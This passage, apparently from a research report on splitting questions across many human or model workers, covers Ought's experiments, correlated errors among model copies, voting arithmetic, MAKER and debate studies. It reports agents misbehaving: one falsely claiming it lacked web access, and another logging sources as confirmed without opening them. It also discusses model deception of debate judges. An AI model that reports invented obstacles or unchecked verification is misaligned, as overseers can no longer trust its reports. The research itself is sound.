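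People can do this too, but an experiment by Ought (2020) suggests that they hold back when the format lets them. Participants estimated how likely various claims about film reviews were to be true, and some of them saw no evidence. The median answer from that group was 50% for both true and false claims, which is what an honest worker should reply. But the scale from 0% to 100% made it easy to express ignorance, and a model might do just as well if its reply had to include a probability. A node that accepts only an answer encourages both people and models to guess.

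Agents also make the opposite mistake. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with ordinary commands. Its peers accepted this, and none of them tried again.

Weaker models also fail by giving replies in the wrong format, which the program then can't use. *MASLab* (2025) reports that this caused 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems for a system built on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model. The figure comes from one system that needed output in an unusually strict format, and it is a poor guide to stronger models.

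### Combining answers

Ought's record of people building on each other's work comes mainly from Relay, a web app it ran alongside Mosaic. Participants took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, which combine mathematics and programming. Each person had 10 minutes, then left notes and code for the next. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four.

That result is hard to interpret as evidence against splitting up work. Each problem received an average of about 70 minutes of work in total, and many participants might have failed even with unlimited time, because not all of them were good enough to solve these puzzles alone. Copies of one model all have the same skill, so an experimenter can first check that a single copy solves the problem and then measure how much splitting the work lowers performance.

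Handovers also caused trouble in Relay. Participants were strangers who couldn't be sure that the code they inherited was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't. They also needed several attempts to learn to leave the next person in a better position instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. Useful habits included restating the problem more simply and writing tests for the parts already done.

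Models have their own handover problems. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes one scheme that divides them into missing data, references that change meaning, corrupted messages, and receivers that lack the ability to carry out the request. The worker's reply of "about 300" for the bathtub, without the unit, would be an example of missing data.

A worker that receives a subanswer can accept a false one, or ignore a true one and answer from memory. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how much a model's final answer depends on the steps before it. They compared three methods. In the first, chain of thought, the model reasons in ordinary prose before it answers. In the second, it writes subquestions and answers them in a single context. The third is the small tree described above, with a separate context for each subquestion.

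To test whether the answer depended on a given step, they had the model rewrite that step to include a mistake, continue from there, and answer again. If the answer didn't change, the step may not have mattered. In a separate test, they added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
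|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. By their measures, the tree was the most faithful of the three methods but also the least accurate. Isolation improved faithfulness because a worker who is asked only when a band formed can't see which answer the user hopes to hear. Even so, about two thirds of the tree's answers stayed the same after a mistake was planted in the reasoning. In some cases the mistake was probably irrelevant, and in others the model may have answered from what it already knew.

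Testing workers with planted mistakes can penalise good work. A careful worker who is told that a bathtub holds 300 cubic centimetres should reject the reply and keep the right answer, but would then count as unfaithful, while a worker who accepted the reply would count as faithful. A high score therefore shows that the steps influence the answer, which is useful to a reviewer, but leaves open whether the worker would notice a bad subanswer.

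Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and compare each node's input and output across the two runs. Another model scores how much the content changed and, separately, how serious the errors are in each version. These scores can show whether a worker passed on an error or corrected it, even if the tree's final answer is the same.

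In recent models, the better-documented problem is accepting claims without checking them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim, though agents sometimes redid a calculation. One lead agent received quotations from websites through a peer and recorded "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. These agents worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposing interests, so they had more reason to be suspicious than the workers in a tree. The researchers used models to tag most of the runs, and they make claims about which failures occur, not how often.

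*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed agent runs back to the step where the error entered. In logs that other researchers published in 2025, invented facts typically led to a visible symptom after five steps, and misread tool results after 8.5 steps, though the second figure rests on only ten runs.

Models also ignore good subanswers. In 1.9% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified, an agent disregarded what another had told it. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe facts that appeared in a message but never reached the final document. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from forecasting. In one, an agent with the correct minority view gave way to criticism from the others, and in another, the group settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. These are single cases, and committees of people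 can make both mistakes too.

### Judging a step

Ought's 2020 experiment, the most careful record of human judging, tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine each step.

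Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. None of them saw the review itself. At least four people judged each step, and Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates as the step's score. For example, if four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, so with a threshold of 50% the step would fail. If any step failed, the whole claim counted as false.

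Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and collected 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted:

| What the argument contained | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

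These figures overstate the method's performance because Ought chose each row's percentile and threshold after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The 91% is 10 of 11 accepted claims. Under three other settings, the arguments with subclaims gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, and always rejecting the claim would have given 51%. The results don't show whether adding subclaims improves on quotations alone.

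The method was brittle because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. The setting that produced the 91% used the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates, which is close to the lowest, and a threshold of 23%. In effect, a single judge with strong doubts about any step could get a claim rejected. Averaging the estimates would have let more false claims through.

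Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of the other settings. In eight of them, judges had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges assumed the missing connection, and the opposing expert couldn't object because the rules allowed only quotations.

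Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 cases in which judges rejected a true claim. In other cases, the evidence was spread over whole paragraphs and no short quotation could convey it. The same Ought staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, so the results may not carry over to claims from elsewhere. Evans (2020) posted the study on the forum LessWrong as *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In the only comment, added later, the researcher Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups.

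Models acting as judges also let bad work through, but usually because they check the wrong thing. In the runs Cemri and colleagues classified, 8.2% of the failures came from missing or incomplete checks and 9.1% from incorrect ones. In one example, the checking agents approved a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess.

More surprisingly, a model may record a problem without dealing with it. In runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a shopping agent noted that a merchant's out-of-stock claim contradicted the warehouse records, but gave up on the purchase anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports something similar for Magentic-One, a system whose lead agent keeps a ledger of progress. The system detected a problem in 41% of its failed runs, mostly because the ledger flagged loops, but detecting the problem didn't lead to an effective response.

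In Ought's experiment, the judges saw only the text on the page, so they couldn't investigate further. The agents often could have investigated but didn't. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened only where the rules forced it, as when a program compared two sets of numbers and blocked the next step until they matched. This suggests making the check a separate node in the tree, with a result the worker above can't skip.

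### What models do better, and what fools both

Using models would reduce or remove some of Ought's difficulties. Mosaic's sessions were small, while the program Ding and colleagues used can run 128 helpers at once. A model doesn't tire of a tree after two months, although, as the loops show, it may also keep going when it should stop. Ought had so few judges that some saw several steps of the same argument, and it had to ask them whether an earlier step had influenced them. A model that starts every call with an empty context doesn't remember earlier steps.

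Models are also more consistent than human workers, since the same model with the same prompt will usually give similar judgments. Using models would have removed much of the variation that made Ought's results so sensitive to their settings, but it would also have removed the lone sceptics. If every copy finds a bad step plausible, the lowest of ten judgments is no more useful than the average.

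Both model and human workers are more likely to fail when a false statement is easy to believe. Psychologists have long known that people judge an argument partly by whether they find its conclusion believable, and the judges who filled the gap in the argument about the banned film may have done something similar. Figurative language also misled them. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quoted reviewer called its characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but nobody could tell that from those words alone.

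Models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up many of the same beliefs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model scored 75.3% when it answered subquestions in separate contexts, barely above the 74.7% it scored when it answered directly after seeing some examples. Separate contexts keep leaf workers from seeing the user's opinion, but they don't remove misconceptions the model has already learned. The user's suggestion still lowered the tree's score by 9.2 points, probably because the calls that split the question and combined the answers could see it.

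The table lists typical failures and checks that would catch them. Some checks come from the studies above. Others, such as asking questions that have no answer, are based on how the failures arise.

| Job | Typical human failure | What catches it | Typical model failure | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a question | No shared strategy, so trees grow too large to finish | A small team that works out a strategy in advance; experts who settle the less interesting branches | Subquestions that make no sense alone; needless or missing splits that depend on the wording | A "can't answer this" reply that forces a rewording; a run without splitting; several wordings of the same task |
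| Answering a leaf | Slips, haste and uneven skill | Several workers and a vote; a screening test | A plausible answer built on assumptions | A few questions with no answer, mixed in with the rest; a program that checks each quotation against its source |
| Combining answers | Inherited mistakes; overlooked gaps between the parts and the conclusion | Tests for each finished part; an opponent who can object in their own words | Accepting a false subanswer, or ignoring a true one | Paired runs with and without a planted error; retrieved evidence at the node that passes errors on |
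| Judging a step | Wide disagreement and a lean towards "true" | Many judges, with a threshold fixed in advance on claims whose truth is known | A superficial check, or a recorded problem that nobody acts on | A separate program that does the check and blocks the next step |

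## How do errors at single nodes add up when the workers are copies of one model?

A mistake that is rare at any one node is almost certain to happen somewhere in a large tree. The usual defence is to have several workers answer each question and vote. But voting removes only mistakes the workers don't share, and copies of one model share most of their mistakes.

### A thousand nodes that must all be right

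Suppose a tree has 1,000 nodes, each worker is right 99% of the time, mistakes at different nodes are independent, and one wrong node spoils the final answer. The chance that the tree succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000.

Now suppose that three workers answer every question independently and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if exactly two workers are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

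3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

A node now fails about once in 3,400 questions instead of once in 100, so the chance that all 1,000 nodes are right is (1 − 0.000298)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because it counts a node as failed whenever two votes are wrong, even if they are for different answers.

Finally, suppose that half of each worker's mistakes are on questions that every copy gets wrong. Each worker is still right 99% of the time, but voting can't help with 0.5% of the questions. On the others, each worker errs about 0.5% of the time, so the majority is wrong with a probability of about 3 × 0.005² = 0.000075. The total is

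0.005 + 0.000075 = 0.005075,

and the tree succeeds with probability (1 − 0.005075)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Extra voters barely change this:

| Share of each worker's mistakes that every copy makes | Three workers per node | Five workers per node | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 29% | 37% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A model's error rate varies from question to question, so real questions don't divide neatly into those that every copy gets wrong and those on which copies err at random. If a model gets a hard question wrong on 70% of its attempts, a majority of nine copies is wrong 90% of the time, so voting increases the error. If the model is wrong on 30% of its attempts, nine votes reduce the error to 10%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share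 of questions on which a single voter is wrong more often than right.

The way a tree counts votes also affects its error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a single vote among nine workers with a hierarchy in which three groups of three each pass on only their majority verdict. If workers err independently 10% of the time, its formulas give an error of 0.09% for the single vote and 0.23% for the hierarchy, because the hierarchy does not pass on how close each group's vote was.

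### When some nodes can be wrong

Few trees are so fragile that one wrong node always spoils the result, because the worker above may notice a bad reply. Take a tree that splits three ways for six levels, which has 1,093 nodes. Each worker does their own job correctly 99% of the time, and catches and repairs a wrong reply from below with probability c. If replies from one level are wrong with probability w, replies from the level above are wrong with probability

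1 − 0.99 × (1 − (1 − c) × w)³.

If w = 1% at the leaves, the root's answer is right 75% of the time when workers catch half of the wrong replies, and 98.6% of the time when they catch 90%. While errors are rare, each level multiplies the error rate by about 3 × (1 − c), where c is the share of wrong replies that workers catch, and adds another percentage point. The error rate therefore levels off as the tree gets deeper if workers catch more than two thirds of the wrong replies.

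This is far better than one in 23,000, but it assumes that the worker above has an independent chance of noticing each mistake. If both workers are copies of the same model, they will often accept the same wrong replies. Suppose that half of all mistakes are of a kind that no copy higher in the tree would question. Then the root is right at most 0.995¹⁰⁹³, or 0.4%, of the time, even if the workers catch every other mistake.

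A numerical answer can also be useful without being exactly right. In the bathtub tree, if the guesses for length, width and depth are each off by a factor of 1.2 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the volume is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. If a model overestimates all three by that factor, the volume is 1.2³, or about 1.7, times too large, and another copy would repeat the overestimate.

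Mistakes can do less damage when they cluster in a few trees, however. If a model is wrong at 10% of the nodes in one tree out of ten and never wrong in the others, its average accuracy is 99%, but nine trees out of ten contain no mistakes. An experimenter therefore needs to know both how common mistakes are and how they are distributed across root questions.

### How alike are copies of one model?

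Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the overlap on Fermi questions like the one about the bathtub. They had 15 small and medium-sized open-weight models answer 529 questions about 350 times each, in teams of 2 to 30 copies. They divided each error into the model's average error on that question and the variation from one attempt to the next. Averaging several copies can reduce only the variation, but for the median model the average error on the question accounted for 90.6% of the total variance.

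A standard formula converts this share, written ρ, into the number of independent workers that a team of N is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

With an error correlation of ρ = 0.906, 30 copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent workers. In the median case, using 30 copies instead of one reduced the error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies' answers to each question had been centred on the truth.

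The copies gave these answers before any communication, so they weren't influencing each other. On a given question, their answers scattered around the same wrong value, and one attempt's deviation from that value didn't predict another's. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the dividing line at about two million, but this tendency explained only 17% of the shared error in the median case.

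The models tested were weak at this task. A single copy came within a factor of about three of the correct answer on only 12% to 34% of the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič didn't test frontier models and switched off extended reasoning, so copies of a stronger model might share much less error.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested 28 models, eight of them commercial, on a different job. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to trick questions, which resembles judging a step in a tree. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between the hidden tendencies behind two votes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority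 vote of three samples hardly improved on using one.

An experimenter who runs the same tree ten times and gets the same answer each time learns that the model is consistent, but learns very little about whether it is right.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Using a different model for each vote helps, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

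This matters for votes with many possible answers, where two correct votes out of five can win if the three wrong votes are scattered, but not if they agree. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the models' companies, architectures and sizes. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so an experimenter who picks models from different companies may be getting the same model twice. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

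Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If this happens on 91% of questions instead, the models are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

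One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend.

Models' errors also overlap heavily in newer measurements. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

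In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, eight in another and four in a third. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item. The overlap doesn't prove that the models have a common blind spot, because some items may be harder than others, and a wrong label would make every correct model look mistaken. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for bad labels and flagged 5.5% of their questions as suspicious. Removing these changed the average errors by only about 5%.

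Li and Hai found a correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. In a simplified version of their model, where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, an unlimited committee is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is here the correlation between votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 80% and ρ = 0.6, the committee is still wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single voter. With p = 99%, it is wrong 0.13% of the time, and the tree of 1,000 nodes succeeds about 26% of the time. That last figure stretches the formula well beyond the accuracies at which Li and Hai tested it, but it suggests that mixing models can turn a hopeless tree into an unreliable one.

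### How much do people's mistakes overlap?

People's errors also overlap, but seemingly less than models' errors do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro didn't measure this correlation for people, but cites Mannes and colleagues (2014) for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for teams, an unlimited number of models correlated at 0.77 is equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters, while an unlimited number of people is equivalent to between about three and ten.

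In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to spot synthetic images in legal evidence. Across 999 images, the successes and failures of any two models correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, while those of people and any one model correlated at 0.26 to 0.34.

Some human mistakes are predictable, though. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models often got the same everyday reasoning questions wrong. For 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, one model's answers matched individual participants' answers about as well as participants' answers matched each other. Ought's judges also tended to overlook the same gap when a claim about a film sounded plausible. A human tree with three votes per node would therefore also fall short of 74%, but probably by less than a tree of copies would.

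### MAKER: a million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that appears to contradict all this. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

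MAKER uses a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt.

The program keeps collecting votes on each move until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

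1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With p = 99% and k = 2, the vote picks the wrong answer at about one node in 9,800, so a tree of 1,000 nodes succeeds 90% of the time. Each node needs just over two votes on average. A majority of three settles a one-to-one tie with one more vote, but under this rule, voting continues until one answer leads by two.

Over a million steps, the same worker would succeed 34% of the time with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4. Each increase of one in k divides the error per step by about 99, so the k that a task requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

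This depends on splitting the task as finely as possible. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two votes would agree only if every move matched, and a worker that gets 99% of individual moves right would rarely get all 1,000 right. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

They estimated the error rate on a sample of steps, chose k = 3, and completed the puzzle without an error. The formula assumes that repeated attempts at the same step are independent. The attempts were close enough to independent partly because the program discarded badly formatted replies and replies longer than 750 tokens, which tended to come from a model going round in circles. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independence would predict.

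One step still took 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but some replies mistook the first disk listed on one peg, 14, for the top disk, which was 2, and chose the wrong move. These replies wrote the new position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes because the program counts votes together only if they match exactly.

The puzzle suits this method for several reasons. The prompt gave the workers the strategy, so none had to decide how to split the problem. The steps were all alike, and the error rate stayed steady as the number of disks grew, so a small sample was enough to choose k. Each reply was short and had one correct form, so a program could count votes. Following the rule needs no knowledge of the world. The model's mistakes were mostly slips, which another attempt tends to fix, and the run's success suggests that the model was not usually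 wrong on any step.

A tree that estimates the volume of a bathtub lacks most of these features. Its questions vary in difficulty, two good ways to split a question can look different, and a model with a false belief will still have it on the next attempt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and say their main experiment tests only the first.

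In a smaller experiment, agents did split the problems themselves and voted on the splits as well as the answers. The system multiplied five-digit numbers without an error and six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. This setup is closer to a decomposition tree, but multiplication also has well-known procedures and exact answers.

### Lowering the shared error

A remedy can make workers disagree more without making them any better as a team. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared several on their Fermi questions:

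| What changed | Compared with | Team's error |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty copies answer | One copy | 1.7% lower |
| Five copies see each other's answers and revise twice | One copy | 2.1% lower |
| The copies' replies vary more | Less varied replies | Within about 1% |
| Five models each get a different template for splitting the problem | The same instructions for all five | 4.6% lower, possibly by chance |
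| Five different models of similar accuracy answer | Teams of copies of each model | 6.6% lower |

Discussion between copies removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left their shared error unchanged. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers on their own improved at least as much as copies that saw each other's answers. A tree in which copies confer before they reply would look more certain without being more accurate.

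Varied instructions may do more, especially if they lead workers to split a question differently. The templates in the table reduced the shared part of the error by about 10%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant after Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for testing six prompt changes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which should help when the particular wording confuses the model, as may have happened on the step that took 18 votes.

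Mixing models gave the largest gain in the table, but the mixture was no better than a team of copies of its best member. An experimenter who knows which model is best may do as well by using only copies of it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, got more from a mixture by fitting a weight for each of 15 models on 160 prediction-market questions with known outcomes. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts beat every single model and every simple average. The same approach would work for a tree only if the experimenter had similar questions with known answers.

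Checking work with code can remove shared error completely, because the result doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source or that a move in the puzzle is legal. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes such deterministic checks from MAKER's votes, which repeat a random process. If programs could eliminate errors at 900 of the 1,000 nodes, the tree with three votes per node and half of its errors shared would succeed 60% of the time instead of 0.6%.

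However, the program has to check the part that goes wrong. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and left the multiplication to a program, the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models were choosing the wrong factors, which a program that only multiplies can't correct. Looking up each factor, like the dime's volume in the bathtub tree, might help more, but they didn't test that.

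A person is the best remedy for nodes that no program can check. In the image test, the typical correlation was about 0.75 between two models and 0.3 between a person and a model. By the formula for teams, two equally accurate workers therefore count as 1.1 independent workers if both are models and 1.5 if one is a person. Equal accuracy matters, since most of the ways He and colleagues combined GPT-4 with a paid crowd did worse than GPT-4 alone. The person must also answer without consulting a model. If human time is limited, the top of the tree is the natural place to use it, because few or no workers above can catch a mistake there, and the top three levels of the 1,093-node tree contain only 13 nodes.

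## Do model-run trees show what human-run trees would do?

Running a tree with models at every node shows how often that tree finds the right answer. To infer how a human-run tree would do, an experimenter has to specify which people would run it, because hired strangers, trained workers and the idealised people in HCH would behave differently in the same tree. The experimenter also has to know why the model tree succeeded or failed, because a model may succeed by already knowing the answer or fail because of a weakness that people don't have.

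### Which people?

Hired workers are strangers who accept a task online and read short instructions. Their skill varies widely, and most of the crowd workers who labelled biomedical abstracts for He and colleagues did little better than guessing.

Trained and motivated workers are people the experimenter has selected, who have practised the task and want to do it well. A model can be a good stand-in for them but a bad one for hired strangers. On those abstracts, GPT-4 came close to a computer scientist who knew the task, so results from a tree of GPT-4 workers would probably have greatly overestimated how well a tree of strangers would do.

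HCH is harder to pin down because its definition leaves open what kind of person does the work. The simplest picture is a hired worker, Bob, who reads a question in ordinary language, thinks for a few minutes, and then asks subquestions or replies. One might trust a tree of Bobs because Bob means well, uses concepts that other people share, and writes messages that a reviewer can read, but thousands of Bobs, each acting sensibly, might still hand the work over to an unsafe process.

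In a more demanding picture, a team of safety researchers does most of the thinking in advance. They could write down, say, 100 million possible questions, each with the subquestions to ask and a simple program for combining the replies. The "person" in HCH would then be a lookup table. Or the team could write a manual on how to split questions safely, and Bob could study and apply it while the team monitors his work. This avoids writing out the full table, which would be too large, just as it is easier to train a translator than to list the translations of all ten-word sentences. Bob can also handle small surprises that a table would miss, such as a typo in a question. In both versions, the main reason to trust the tree is the quality of the team's preparation.

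A model that replaces the hired Bob needs his judgment and good intentions, which nobody has written down. If Bob follows a manual instead, the model needs to apply the manual as the team meant it, and the team can check the model's work against the text. A model with a good manual in its prompt may therefore come closer to the manual version of HCH than strangers hired for an afternoon. But the team would have to repeat part of its preparation, because it would have learned how the manual gets misapplied by watching people, and a model may make different mistakes.

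Experiments with people are also only proxies for HCH. Different workers take turns at a node and know only what the notes tell them. Ought pointed out that letting workers delete notes makes the experiments even less like HCH, because a newcomer can't remember the earlier versions as a single person would. Human trees also have to be small. Even if 50 strangers with 15 minutes each can't solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they haven't read, HCH might, because its tree could be millions of times larger and could spend most of its effort on the missing background.

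### Four ways to read a result

The success or failure of a model-run tree bears on whether the task can be split into small pieces at all and whether people would split it well.

| | Can the task be split? | Would people split it well? |
|---|---|---|
| The model tree succeeds | Good evidence that it can, if the splitting did the work and not the model's knowledge | Weak evidence, because people may not find the same split or manage every node |
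| The model tree fails | Weak evidence that it can't, because another split or a better worker might succeed | Evidence that they wouldn't, but only if people share the weakness that caused the failure |

Suppose a tree answers questions about the plot of a novel, and each leaf worker sees one page. If the novel is famous, the worker at the root may remember the plot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) noticed this problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which used public-domain science-fiction stories. The stories were probably in GPT-4's training data, so it would be hard to guarantee that the model relied only on the excerpts it was given.

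The experimenter can test whether the model already knows the text by asking it the root question without the text or the tree. Accuracy close to guessing is reassuring, but a model that can't recall the plot unprompted may still recognise it from a quotation. The leaf workers may also supply facts that no hired worker would know. Unpublished texts are safer because the model is less likely to have seen them in training.

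If the model had no such advantage, its success shows that the task can be split, because the trace contains a series of small steps that lead to the answer whoever finds them. It is less certain that people would find those steps, partly because they work more slowly and so ask fewer questions in the same time. The answer to one subquestion often suggests the next, so workers ask better questions as they understand more. If each answer increased a worker's understanding by 10%, it would grow by a factor of 2.6 after 10 questions and nearly 14,000 after 100.

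Real progress is much less regular than this, but a model that goes through 100 rounds at one node still has an advantage over a person who has time for ten. The person can't make up for the missing rounds by delegating more work, because the workers below send back only their answers, not the understanding they gained. An experimenter who wants to learn about people should therefore give the model only as many rounds per node as a person could manage.

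Failures in model-run trees need the same scrutiny, because people might not make those mistakes. Most people wouldn't keep asking a colleague for a document the colleague doesn't have, so an agent's failure of this kind is weak evidence about how people would do. But when a model accepts a plausible conclusion without noticing a gap in the evidence, a human-run tree might well fail in the same place, since Ought's human judges made that mistake too.

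Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the experimenter starts out thinking that a human tree has a 50% chance of succeeding at some task, and then sees the result of a model tree:

| Model tree succeeds where people would succeed | Model tree succeeds where people would fail | Chance that people succeed, after a model success | Chance that people succeed, after a model failure |
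|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 50% of the time | 62% | 29% |
| 80% of the time | 10% of the time | 89% | 18% |
| 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 83% | 36% |

In the top row, the model often succeeds from memory, so its success proves little. In the middle row, the experimenter has removed that advantage, and both success and failure become more informative. In the bottom row, the model also has weaknesses that people lack. Its success is still good evidence that a human tree would succeed, but even if the model fails, a human tree now has a better than one-in-three chance of succeeding.

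### Human and model judges of the same arguments

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that ran the same decomposition tree with people and then with models. The closest comparisons come from debate, in which two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge does much the same job as a worker who accepts or rejects a reply from lower in the tree, but nobody in a debate has to split a question.

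Michael and colleagues had 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argue and judge questions about the science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the story, only the arguments and short quotations that the program marked as genuine. Some judges instead questioned a single consultant, who argued for one answer that was wrong half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans and 74% after questioning a human consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

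Debate lost its advantage over a single adviser with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did, which was more often than when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74%). GPT-4 also tended to repeat quotations it had already used. An experimenter who tested only GPT-4 would have concluded that a single adviser is as good as a debate. Similarly, in a tree where one participant tries to mislead the others, like Ought's game with music reviews, a model that deceives badly would make the tree look more resistant to deception than it is.

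Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection and kept models as the debaters, but compared human judges with model judges:

| Help available to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant, wrong half of the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

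Model and human judges both did best with a debate and worst without help, and debate raised both groups' scores by 28 points over no help. But debate beat the consultant by 22 points for models and only 10 for people, because the consultant raised people's scores by 18 points and models' by only 6. An experiment with only model judges would have shown that debate was the better method but exaggerated its lead. The models scored 48% without help, which is about what guessing would give, so memories of the stories probably didn't inflate their other scores much.

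Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people for this experiment, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. The models might well have done better than untrained, unselected strangers.

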